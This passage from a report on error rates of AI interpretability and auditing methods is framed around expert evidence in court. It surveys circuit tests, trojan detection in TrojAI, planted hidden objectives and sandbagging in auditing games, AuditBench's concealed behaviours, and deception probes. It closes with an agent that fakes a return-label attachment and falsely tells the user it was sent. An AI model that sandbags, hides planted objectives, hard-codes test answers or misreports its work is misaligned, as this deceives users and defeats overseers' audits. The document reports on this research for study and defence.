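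| Indirect object ("John gave an apple to" Mary) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the war example) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if the data show otherwise. An ideal circuit would fail a given test at most 5% of the time, so a failure is strong evidence that the circuit is not ideal. A pass is weaker evidence, because almost any circuit would pass a test on too few sentences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. Under Rule 702 the side offering the expert bears the burden, so a court should be wary of a claim that a circuit passed unless someone has made that measurement.

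The sufficiency test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, as a court would. The null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit has less than a 90% chance of reproducing the model better than a random circuit of a chosen size. The test compares the candidate with 100 random circuits, and the candidate must beat at least 96 of them for the hypothesis to be rejected at the 5% level. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which had failed every ideal test, did significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections.

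So the published circuits include parts that matter to the model's behaviour, but they are not complete mechanisms. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. For both circuits, their evidence supports the claim that these parts matter to the behaviour, but not the claim that the model uses exactly these parts.

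The damage caused by overwriting part of a model can be a misleading measure of that part's importance. In the same study, overwriting either GPT-2 circuit with activations from another sentence did more damage than overwriting the entire model, even though the circuit is only part of the model. The pattern vanished when the activations were set to zero instead, which showed that the choice of reference values had produced it.

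### Compiling a program into a network

The two circuits that passed every test came from Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built at Google DeepMind. Tracr translates a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, much as an ordinary compiler translates a program into machine code. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position in a sequence separately, as MLP layers do, and others collect information from several positions, as attention layers do.

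One example program reports what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". Given "xacx", it should answer 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the calculation, in which the input symbols determine a variable "is this an x?" and the average of that variable gives the answer.
2. It works out every value that each variable could take.
3. It translates each operation into a ready-made block, so the "x" check becomes an MLP block and the averaging becomes an attention block.
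4. It assigns the blocks to layers, in an order that respects which results depend on which.
5. It gives every variable its own reserved space in the network's activations and connects the blocks.
6. It writes out the numerical weights.

The researchers now have an exact answer key. If an interpretability method attributes the averaging to the MLP layer, it is wrong.

Compiled models are unlike trained networks. Most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own space, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into shared space. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but it now encoded each number's target position differently, so the answer key was no longer exactly right. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement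 for a method, not as full validation.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a better compromise. They train an ordinary-looking transformer from scratch to follow the same steps as the compiled model, mainly by swapping activations. For example, they run the network on "xacx", but replace the activations of the part that should check for "x" with those it would have on another input, such as "aaxa". They make the same swap in the compiled model, and training penalises the new network whenever the two outputs differ. This trains each chosen part to carry out its assigned step.

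Earlier researchers had stopped there, so the rest of the network could still affect the output in unknown ways. InterpBench adds a penalty whenever a swap outside the intended circuit changes the output. Training continued until the network gave the correct output for every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. The finished weights resemble those of a normally trained network much more closely than Tracr's do. However, the answer key holds only for the kind of input used in training, and parts outside the circuit may still contribute a constant amount to the output.

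The collection now has 86 networks, 85 derived from compiled programs and one from the indirect-object circuit. Using 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues found differences in performance between circuit-finding methods where earlier comparisons had been inconclusive. ACDC, which prunes a network's connections one at a time, outperformed a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004).

### Scoring a circuit connection by connection

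When a network's true circuit is known, researchers can check a method's claimed circuit against it, connection by connection. This lets them calculate the figures a court would want, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary model. Suppose a network has 100 possible connections, 20 of which belong to the true circuit. A method names 20 connections, and 15 of them are right. Its sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false positive rate is 5 out of the 80 connections outside the circuit, or about 6%. Of the 20 connections it names, 5 are wrong, or 25%.

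Most methods give each connection a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so researchers often report AUROC, which here is the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. For *MIB*, a benchmark with public leaderboards, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured AUROC on a network they trained with the InterpBench method to do the indirect-object task. The best method they tested reached 0.81. It is a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting each connection. Simpler versions scored between 0.71 and 0.78.

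Random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences on this single network mean little. The slow method that calculates each connection's effect exactly scored only 0.28, which means it usually ranked the wrong connections above the right ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and note that the effect of cutting one connection can be a poor guide to the effect of cutting several together. The same method had been the best of all at finding a circuit that reproduces GPT-2's behaviour on this task. A method can therefore do well on the usual measure, how closely a circuit imitates the model, without finding the right connections.

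Another part of the benchmark shows how hard it is to interpret a low score without an answer key. It tests whether analysts can locate a given variable inside ordinary models. For two-digit addition, the variable was whether to carry the one, and the best method correctly predicted the effect of swaps 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2. It is unclear from these scores whether the methods failed to find the variable or the models don't add by carrying the one.

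Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations rather than a whole network. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They trained four leading types of autoencoder on these activations and counted a feature as found if some learned direction came close to it. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the four types found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best type found 43%. When all features were equally common, the same type found 99.9% of them, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200.

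An auditor should worry most about rare features, because a hidden backdoor would presumably be active only rarely. On this evidence, an auditor who finds no such danger with a sparse autoencoder has little reason to rule it out.

### Explaining what the parts do

Explaining a circuit requires identifying the right components and working out what each one does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested the second part with AgenticInterpBench, which covers 84 of the InterpBench circuits. They used the original programs to label the function of each of the 163 components. Each label has one of five role tags, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information from several positions, and a sentence describing what the component does in that task.

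The analysts in this test are AI agents, each given the circuit and some inputs and outputs. For each component, the agent observes the activations, proposes a hypothesis, codes an experiment to test it, and tries again if the experiment refutes it. Two language models then grade the written explanations against the answer key, and the lower grade counts.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
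|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1, half marks allowed) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Overall task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

These are some of the few measured error rates for narrative explanations of a network. The best agent assigned the wrong role to about one component in five. An agent that gave every component the same role could have been wrong only 56% of the time, because 72 of the 163 components share one role. The descriptions are closer to what an expert would tell a court, and even the best agents earned little more than half the available marks for them. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

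Khan and colleagues found that the stronger agents usually started with sensible hypotheses and went wrong later, when they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed to run. They also tried the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3, an ordinary trained model, where the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. "Correct" here means agreeing with the published analysis, which an agent may have seen in training. The benchmark avoids this problem because its labels come from the programs, and Khan and colleagues left out the famous indirect-object circuit to avoid it too.

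### Images and tables with known relevant features

Researchers can test feature attribution methods by building a known answer into the data instead of the network. In 2022, Yilun Zhou and colleagues relabeled images so that their original contents no longer predicted the labels, then added a visible change that did. A classifier that gets the new labels right must be using the change, so an attribution method should identify it. Lindner and colleagues note that such designs determine only part of what the model does. They show that the model uses the change, but not how.

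A group led by Stefan Haufe at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national metrology institute, studies suppressor variables. A suppressor is statistically unrelated to the thing being predicted but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

Suppose a model estimates people's body weight from two measurements, their weight on a scale when dressed and the weight of their clothes. The best model subtracts the second from the first. For a man who weighs 80 kg and wears 3 kg of clothes, in a population that averages 70 kg and 2 kg, marginal SHAP gives +11 to the scale reading and −1 to the clothes, which adds up to the 10 kg by which he exceeds the average. The clothes receive a score even though, if heavy people dress like everyone else, the weight of someone's clothes is unrelated to their body weight.

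In 2023, Rick Wilming and colleagues at PTB derived formulas for how popular attribution methods behave in a two-variable problem like this one, and found that most of them gave importance to the suppressor. Benedict Clark, Wilming and Haufe extended the work to images with XAI-TRIS (2024), a benchmark in which Tetris-like shapes in a noisy background determine the correct class. They placed the shapes, so they know which pixels matter. Popular methods often did no better than random scores or an edge detector, much as Adebayo's experiments would suggest.

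Whether a score for a suppressor is an error depends on whether the claim is about the model or the world. The PTB group treats a feature as relevant only if it is statistically related to the outcome, so it counts any importance given to the clothes as a false positive. But the −1 correctly describes how the clothes affect the model's output, so PTB's error rates would overstate the mistakes of an expert who claims only to describe the model.

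### From constructed networks to commercial models

Constructed networks are probably easier to interpret than commercial models in most respects. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have fewer than two components on average and never more than ten. Each InterpBench network does a single task, so according to Gupta and colleagues it has few enough features to represent them separately. Training also penalizes any effect on the answer from parts outside the circuit, which removes the backup pathways that make ordinary networks hard to explain.

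In other respects, these tests may be harder than the real problem. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had about 20 active features for every 100 dimensions, and separating so many may be more difficult than separating those in a real model. The autoencoders they trained on Gemma used between 80 and 320 active features for 2,304 dimensions, or roughly 3 to 14 per 100. A network forced to follow a human-written program might also store its variables in ways that ordinary training would never produce, which would put methods designed for natural networks at a disadvantage. Nobody yet knows how these effects balance out, so an error rate from constructed networks cannot be treated as an upper or lower limit on the rate for a frontier model.

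Rankings of methods may carry over to ordinary language models better than error rates do. In MIB, variants of attribution patching ranked near the top both on the network with a known circuit and on most tasks in ordinary language models. The exact method was a clear exception, coming first on GPT-2 and last on the known circuit. A regulator could reasonably use these benchmarks to reject methods that fail on simple networks, or to ask a company why it chose a method that others outperform, but not to certify that the company's explanation of its own model has a 10% chance of being wrong.

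Null models are more useful in a dispute, because an expert with access to the disputed model can make them by randomising it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of randomisation need no retraining and take no more computation than a single run of the model. If a method reports a mechanism in 30% of the random copies, a similar false positive rate on trained models that lack the mechanism would not be surprising. The true rate could well be higher, because random networks are easy negative cases, with no equivalent of the similar-looking prints from different people used in fingerprint studies.

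For a credit model, a lookalike might be a copy that the bank retrained after shuffling the postcodes among applicants so that they carried no information. The copy would otherwise be very similar to the model in court. An auditor would first change postcodes and rerun the copy to confirm that its decisions ignore them. The expert would then use their method to explain a few thousand of the copy's refusals, and every explanation that attributed a refusal to the postcode would be a false positive.

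## Tests on models with planted faults

A regulator deciding whether to approve an auditing method mostly wants to know whether it can tell a faulty model from a sound one. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in some models, leaving others clean, and giving the mixed set to an auditor who doesn't know which are which. Black-box studies of fingerprint examiners use the same design. The answer key lists only which models have the fault. This test comes closer to certification than any other test of interpretability methods, but only if the set includes clean models, and some of the best-known studies include none.

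### Early tests on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022. They added a tag, a stripe or a blurred background to training images so that classifiers would learn to use it as a shortcut, then tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcut to someone who didn't know what to look for. Saliency maps did not do so reliably, and neither did explanations that score human-chosen concepts or rank training examples by their influence on a decision. The blurred background was especially hard to detect. Saliency maps also made some classifiers appear to rely on a shortcut when they did not. The researchers could identify these false positives only because they had included classifiers that did not use the shortcut.

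In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The triggers were small patches, image styles and everyday objects. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Each method only had to highlight the right region, but the methods often failed. Because all 12 trojans were in one network, the study measured how often a method finds a trojan that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent.

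### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a much larger programme, TrojAI, from 2020. The programme's closing report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says it addressed the problem of an organisation that buys or downloads a model, can't see how it was trained, and wants to know whether it contains a trojan.

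The US standards agency, NIST, trained collections of clean and trojaned models. It published part of each collection with labels so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on its own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without internet access so that nobody could look at the test models or adjust an answer by hand. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, which would have let them tune a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error, so NIST held back another set of models to check for this.

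The detectors used two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input pattern that reliably forces a particular output. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful, and an opposing expert can check its result by feeding the reconstructed trigger to the model. Some of the AUROC scores for trigger inversion are given below.

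| Type of model | Date of round | Best team | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

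An AUROC in the low 0.90s can still mean many errors. Suppose a detector's scores for clean models and for trojaned models each follow a bell curve of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.92, it would catch about 76% of trojaned models if it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, but only about 37% if it wrongly flagged 1%.

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The detectors' verdicts were often right, but their probabilities were unreliable. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities and learned to limit the penalty by avoiding extreme ones. The programme later made AUROC its main measure, though AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. This was reasonable for comparing methods, but it is less helpful to a judge who hears that a model is "90% likely" to contain a trojan, because the judge needs to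 know whether nine in ten models given that probability do contain one.

The perfect score for language models also depended on which trojans NIST included. The round included a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the best detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out because their triggers worked less often. Four detectors with perfect official scores varied widely on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing. If many people use a model, an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works only occasionally. Excluding such triggers seems to have introduced the same kind of spectrum bias that misled researchers about the dipstick test for infections. But weaker trojans aren't always much harder to find. In a round on question answering, they lowered the median detector's AUROC by less than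 0.05.

Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. One team did well on the third round's image classifiers but badly on those from the second and fourth, although some teams' later detectors generalised better. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors still worked when the model architecture changed but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate. A developer could change such a setting without thinking it relevant to an audit.

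In one round, which used classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, a detector that looked for abnormal feature attributions reached an AUROC of up to 0.99. But the organisers had used SHAP to design the triggers, picking the features that mattered most to a clean classifier. These triggers may have been easier to detect by examining feature importance than triggers chosen in some other way.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

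In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. The objective was to do whatever the model's training indicated would score well with the systems that rate its answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing supposed flaws in those systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

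Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, adversarial conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

All four teams examined the same model, so the study has one faulty case and no clean ones, and the teams had different access by design. Three successes out of four therefore don't amount to a sensitivity of 75%. The fourth team's failure doesn't show that access to the model's internals was decisive, because the other teams could also search the training data, which included the documents describing the flaws. An outside auditor may never get to see a developer's training data.

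### An audit that included clean models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which auditors could falsely accuse models of sandbagging. A model sandbags if it conceals its abilities during a test, which could lead a regulator that relies on tests of dangerous abilities to believe the model is safer than it is.

One group of researchers, the red team, prepared five models, and another, the blue team, had to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The red team had trained two of them to underperform unless the input contained a password that the blue team didn't have. The password supplied the ground truth, because a jump in a model's score when the red team entered it showed that the model had been concealing an ability.

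The red team designed the three clean models to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared much larger than it was. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
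| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three clean models and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to retrain the models, and it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The team probably overstated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging.

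The most worrying error was the blue team's judgment of Yew. The team had a reference model that it knew to be clean, and Yew was that model with the idle layers added. The team expected a large model to perform better and found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious. An automated transcript reader made a similar mistake with Baobab, treating its 49.9% accuracy on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Expectations also swayed the fingerprint examiners in Dror's experiment.

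The deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, and no other model's scores were raised as consistently. But double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple looked deceptive too, because the blue team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set. As a useful check, the blue team told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's score rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team ignored that probe.

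The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results for Cedar. If somebody had measured how often such probes raise false alarms on models with unusual behavior, the team would have known how much weight to give the results.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. In the two sandbagging models, they found active features with labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. But when they ran the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, on the same tests, the most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. A blinded analyst might well have wrongly concluded from that label that the original model was sandbagging.

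The most effective way to detect sandbagging was to train a model on one correct answer to a task and see whether its score jumped. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. It also raised the science test score of Baobab, a clean model, by 10 percentage points, so the blue team continued to suspect Baobab of sandbagging.

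Taylor and colleagues state that their results can't provide quantitative detection rates. They had ten models, including five from a trial game, and one blue team, which couldn't repeat a game after learning the answers. The red team had made the clean models look guilty, so the false positives in the first phase should not be read as a rate of 100%. In the trial game, where the clean models had no odd habits, the same method of reading transcripts and trying prompts led to no false accusations. The choice of clean models probably explains much of the difference.

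### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat a blinded audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts without memory of the last. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used repeated audits by agents to compare auditing tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include withholding information from users who might harm animals, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two kinds of training that made the models less likely to admit to it when asked.

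The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

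| Extra tool | What it does | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | The model continues many openings of documents | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | The model writes messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | The model continues answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Test archive | The agent reads conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
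| Honesty steering | Researchers shift the activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes a large and varied set of inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion with inputs written by the agent, the agent never used it.

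White-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations partway through the network into predictions of the next word. They also tested activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little.

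White-box tools could still make a large difference in individual cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. With each of two batch tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits, so it didn't need to inspect the model's internals.

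A failed audit doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. Another planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. As with the polygraph, the measured error rate depends on both the tool and its user. A more capable agent might get more from the same features, so anyone who quotes a rate should also name the agent.

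Honesty steering did worse than no tool, partly because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. An auditor who relied on such a confession in court would be presenting a statement that the tool had helped to produce.

### How the planting affects the result

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on fictional documents, such as evaluation reports, that described a model with the behaviour. The effect of adding a white-box tool depended on the training method and on the kind of concealment training that followed.

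| Planted with | Concealment training | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | 6.7 points better than chat |
| Conversations | Less effective | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | More effective | 3.5 points worse than chat |
| Conversations | More effective | 3.8 points worse than chat |

Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, the models trained on documents with less effective concealment, and 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with more effective concealment. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

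Training on documents probably makes a model easier to audit because the documents put the behaviour into words. A model trained on thousands of reports about its bias may produce similar text when a tool gives it the first line of a report. Batch text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group and 82.6% of audits of the other models trained on documents. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore depends on the mix of models the researchers chose. A developer who tested the tool only on models trained on documents could truthfully report a success rate above 80%.

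TrojAI had a similar problem with language models. Where possible, NIST trained its models from scratch, so that even the clean ones differed a great deal from one another. This was too expensive for language models, so NIST retrained copies of an existing model instead. A detector can then compare each copy with the original and look for odd changes, which Reese and colleagues say makes trojans significantly easier to find. The perfect scores came from models of this kind. Linear probes could also detect trojan behaviour in language models, but their performance depended significantly on how the researchers had trained that behaviour into the model.

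In the sandbagging study's trial game, the models had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and one of them sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like that model's ordinary ones. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

Nobody knows whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Narrow retraining changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, so a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models to sandbag directly, without having to reason about it. A model that started sandbagging by itself might need to reason about when to do so, and an auditor could perhaps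 read that reasoning. Tools that succeed on planted faults can fail on natural behaviour. An error rate from these studies therefore measures a tool's performance on one kind of fault planted in one way, and Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each tool on models with many different training histories.

### The missing clean models

AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure false positives, because all 56 models the agent audited have a planted behaviour. The researchers also told the agent this in its instructions. They measured how often the original Llama model shows each behaviour, but only to confirm that the planting had worked, and the agent didn't audit that model. The closed-set firearms studies have the same flaw.

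Allowing ten guesses further inflates the success rate. If at most one of an agent's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour, a 58% success rate means that about 6 guesses in 100 are right. Some of the other 94 may describe real quirks of the original Llama model, which the researchers did not remove, but the benchmark provides no way to tell. A court would get little help from an expert who offered ten theories about a bank's model, one of which was probably correct.

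The agent is currently told that a planted behaviour exists and asked to list close to the maximum number of candidates if the evidence supports that many. It would therefore probably report planted behaviours in a model that has none. This setup is reasonable for comparing tools, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to do, but it can't produce a yes-or-no verdict with an error rate.

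AuditBench's results are compatible with a false positive rate of either 5% or 50%, and the difference matters. Suppose a regulator treated 58% as a sensitivity and used the method where 1 model in 20 has a fault. If the false positive rate were 5%, about 38% of the flagged models would be faulty. If it were 50%, only about 6% would be, which is hardly better than the 5% expected from picking models at random.

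Researchers could recover some of the missing information from past audits by scoring the agent's guesses about one model against the behaviours planted in the others. If the agent often guessed flattery when auditing the model that favours Russia, a correct guess of flattery in another model would be weak evidence that it had discovered anything. This would show how often a guess matches by chance, but not how often an auditor would report a fault in a model with none planted.

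To measure false accusations, testers need clean models that were retrained about as much as the faulty ones, but on harmless material. Otherwise an auditor could score well just by detecting the retraining. Taylor and colleagues gave their clean models odd habits partly for this reason. Clean models are also practical to produce in large numbers. TrojAI included them throughout, and in 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues tested detection methods on 648 language models they had trained to be either benign or malicious.

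It is harder to be sure that a model is clean. TrojAI's detectors repeatedly flagged models in which nobody had planted anything. Some of these models had learned shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". Flagging one is an error if the claim is that somebody tampered with the model, but not if the claim is that the model has a pattern an attacker could exploit. An auditor should say which claim the method supports before anyone counts the errors.

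Researchers can also plant a second fault by accident, so that the answer key lists only one of a model's two faults. In the first version of AuditBench, some models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. The researchers found this in about 20% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned and traced it to a mistake in the data for one kind of concealment training. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

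Taylor and colleagues guarded against hidden faults in their clean models by requiring that, on every task in the game, each model score no more than five percentage points below the one from which the red team had made it. A model that passes could still have a hidden fault that appears only on other tasks, so "clean" in such a study applies only to the tasks that the researchers checked.

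## Deception detectors with a measured false alarm rate

A deception probe scores a model's responses, and an analyst treats a score above a threshold as a sign of lying. Researchers can easily collect thousands of honest responses and count how many the probe wrongly flags. AuditBench has no such count for its auditing tools. Of all interpretability tools, deception probes have results that look most like a forensic error rate. Several studies from 2026 report how many lies a probe catches when it flags about 1% of honest text.

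### How researchers build a probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a widely copied design in 2025. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it in roughly these steps:

1. Collect short statements of fact, and put an instruction in front of each that tells the model to be honest or to deceive.
2. Run the text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) produces a list of several thousand numbers, x.
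3. Train a linear classifier on these lists. It learns a weight for each activation, w, and a constant, b, such that w·x + b tends to be high for the deceptive set and low for the honest one.
4. Score a new response by averaging w·x + b over its tokens.
5. Score many ordinary responses, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it.

The expression w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products. If a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1, then adding a constant of 0.2 would give (0.5 × 3) + (−1 × 1) + 0.2 = 0.7.

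The classifier learns whatever best separates the two sets of text, which may be deception or the presence of an instruction to deceive.

Step 5 determines the false positive rate and is easy to get wrong. The code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe judges a whole response by the average of its token scores. Correcting this mistake reduced the sensitivity from at least 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was too low, so the original false positive rate must have been above 1%.

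Cooney and colleagues also designed their own probe, Did-You-Lie. An analyst asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations when the model answers yes or no. The training examples include models that lie and then confess as well as models that lie and then deny it, so the probe can't succeed just by reading the answer.

### Checking what a model believes

Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. They had found little evidence that earlier test models met this condition, so they trained 13 new ones from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, open models that write out their reasoning before answering. One type acts on a belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's sex. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

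To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept a training example only if the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. But the models were trained on these examples, so they might have learned to write the belief without holding it. The researchers therefore added tasks unlike the training ones, in which the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. For example, "I was very pleased" takes a different form in French for a male and a female speaker, so a translation shows which sex the model assumes. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, some of which were disguised as interview puzzles.

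The researchers then asked each model directly about its secret and about similar things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's hair colour. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score about 0.5. For comparison, they tested the same base models on trivia questions, with prompts that told or pressured them to lie.

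| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies with verified beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's yes/no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the false positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean the detector caught 71% of the lies. At 0.65 it would catch 31%, and at 0.52 only 5%.

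The Goldowsky-Dill design had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. The larger problem seems to have been its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. That threshold hardly separated lies from honest answers to questions about secrets.

A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Reading the reasoning isn't an interpretability method, and it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose lies were visible in their reasoning.

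In tests on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. That is encouraging, but nobody has shown the same trend for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". A developer's safety case might well need such a claim.

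### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They put the agents under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or a notice threatening the agent's future, and checked what each agent told the user against the record of its actions. One agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

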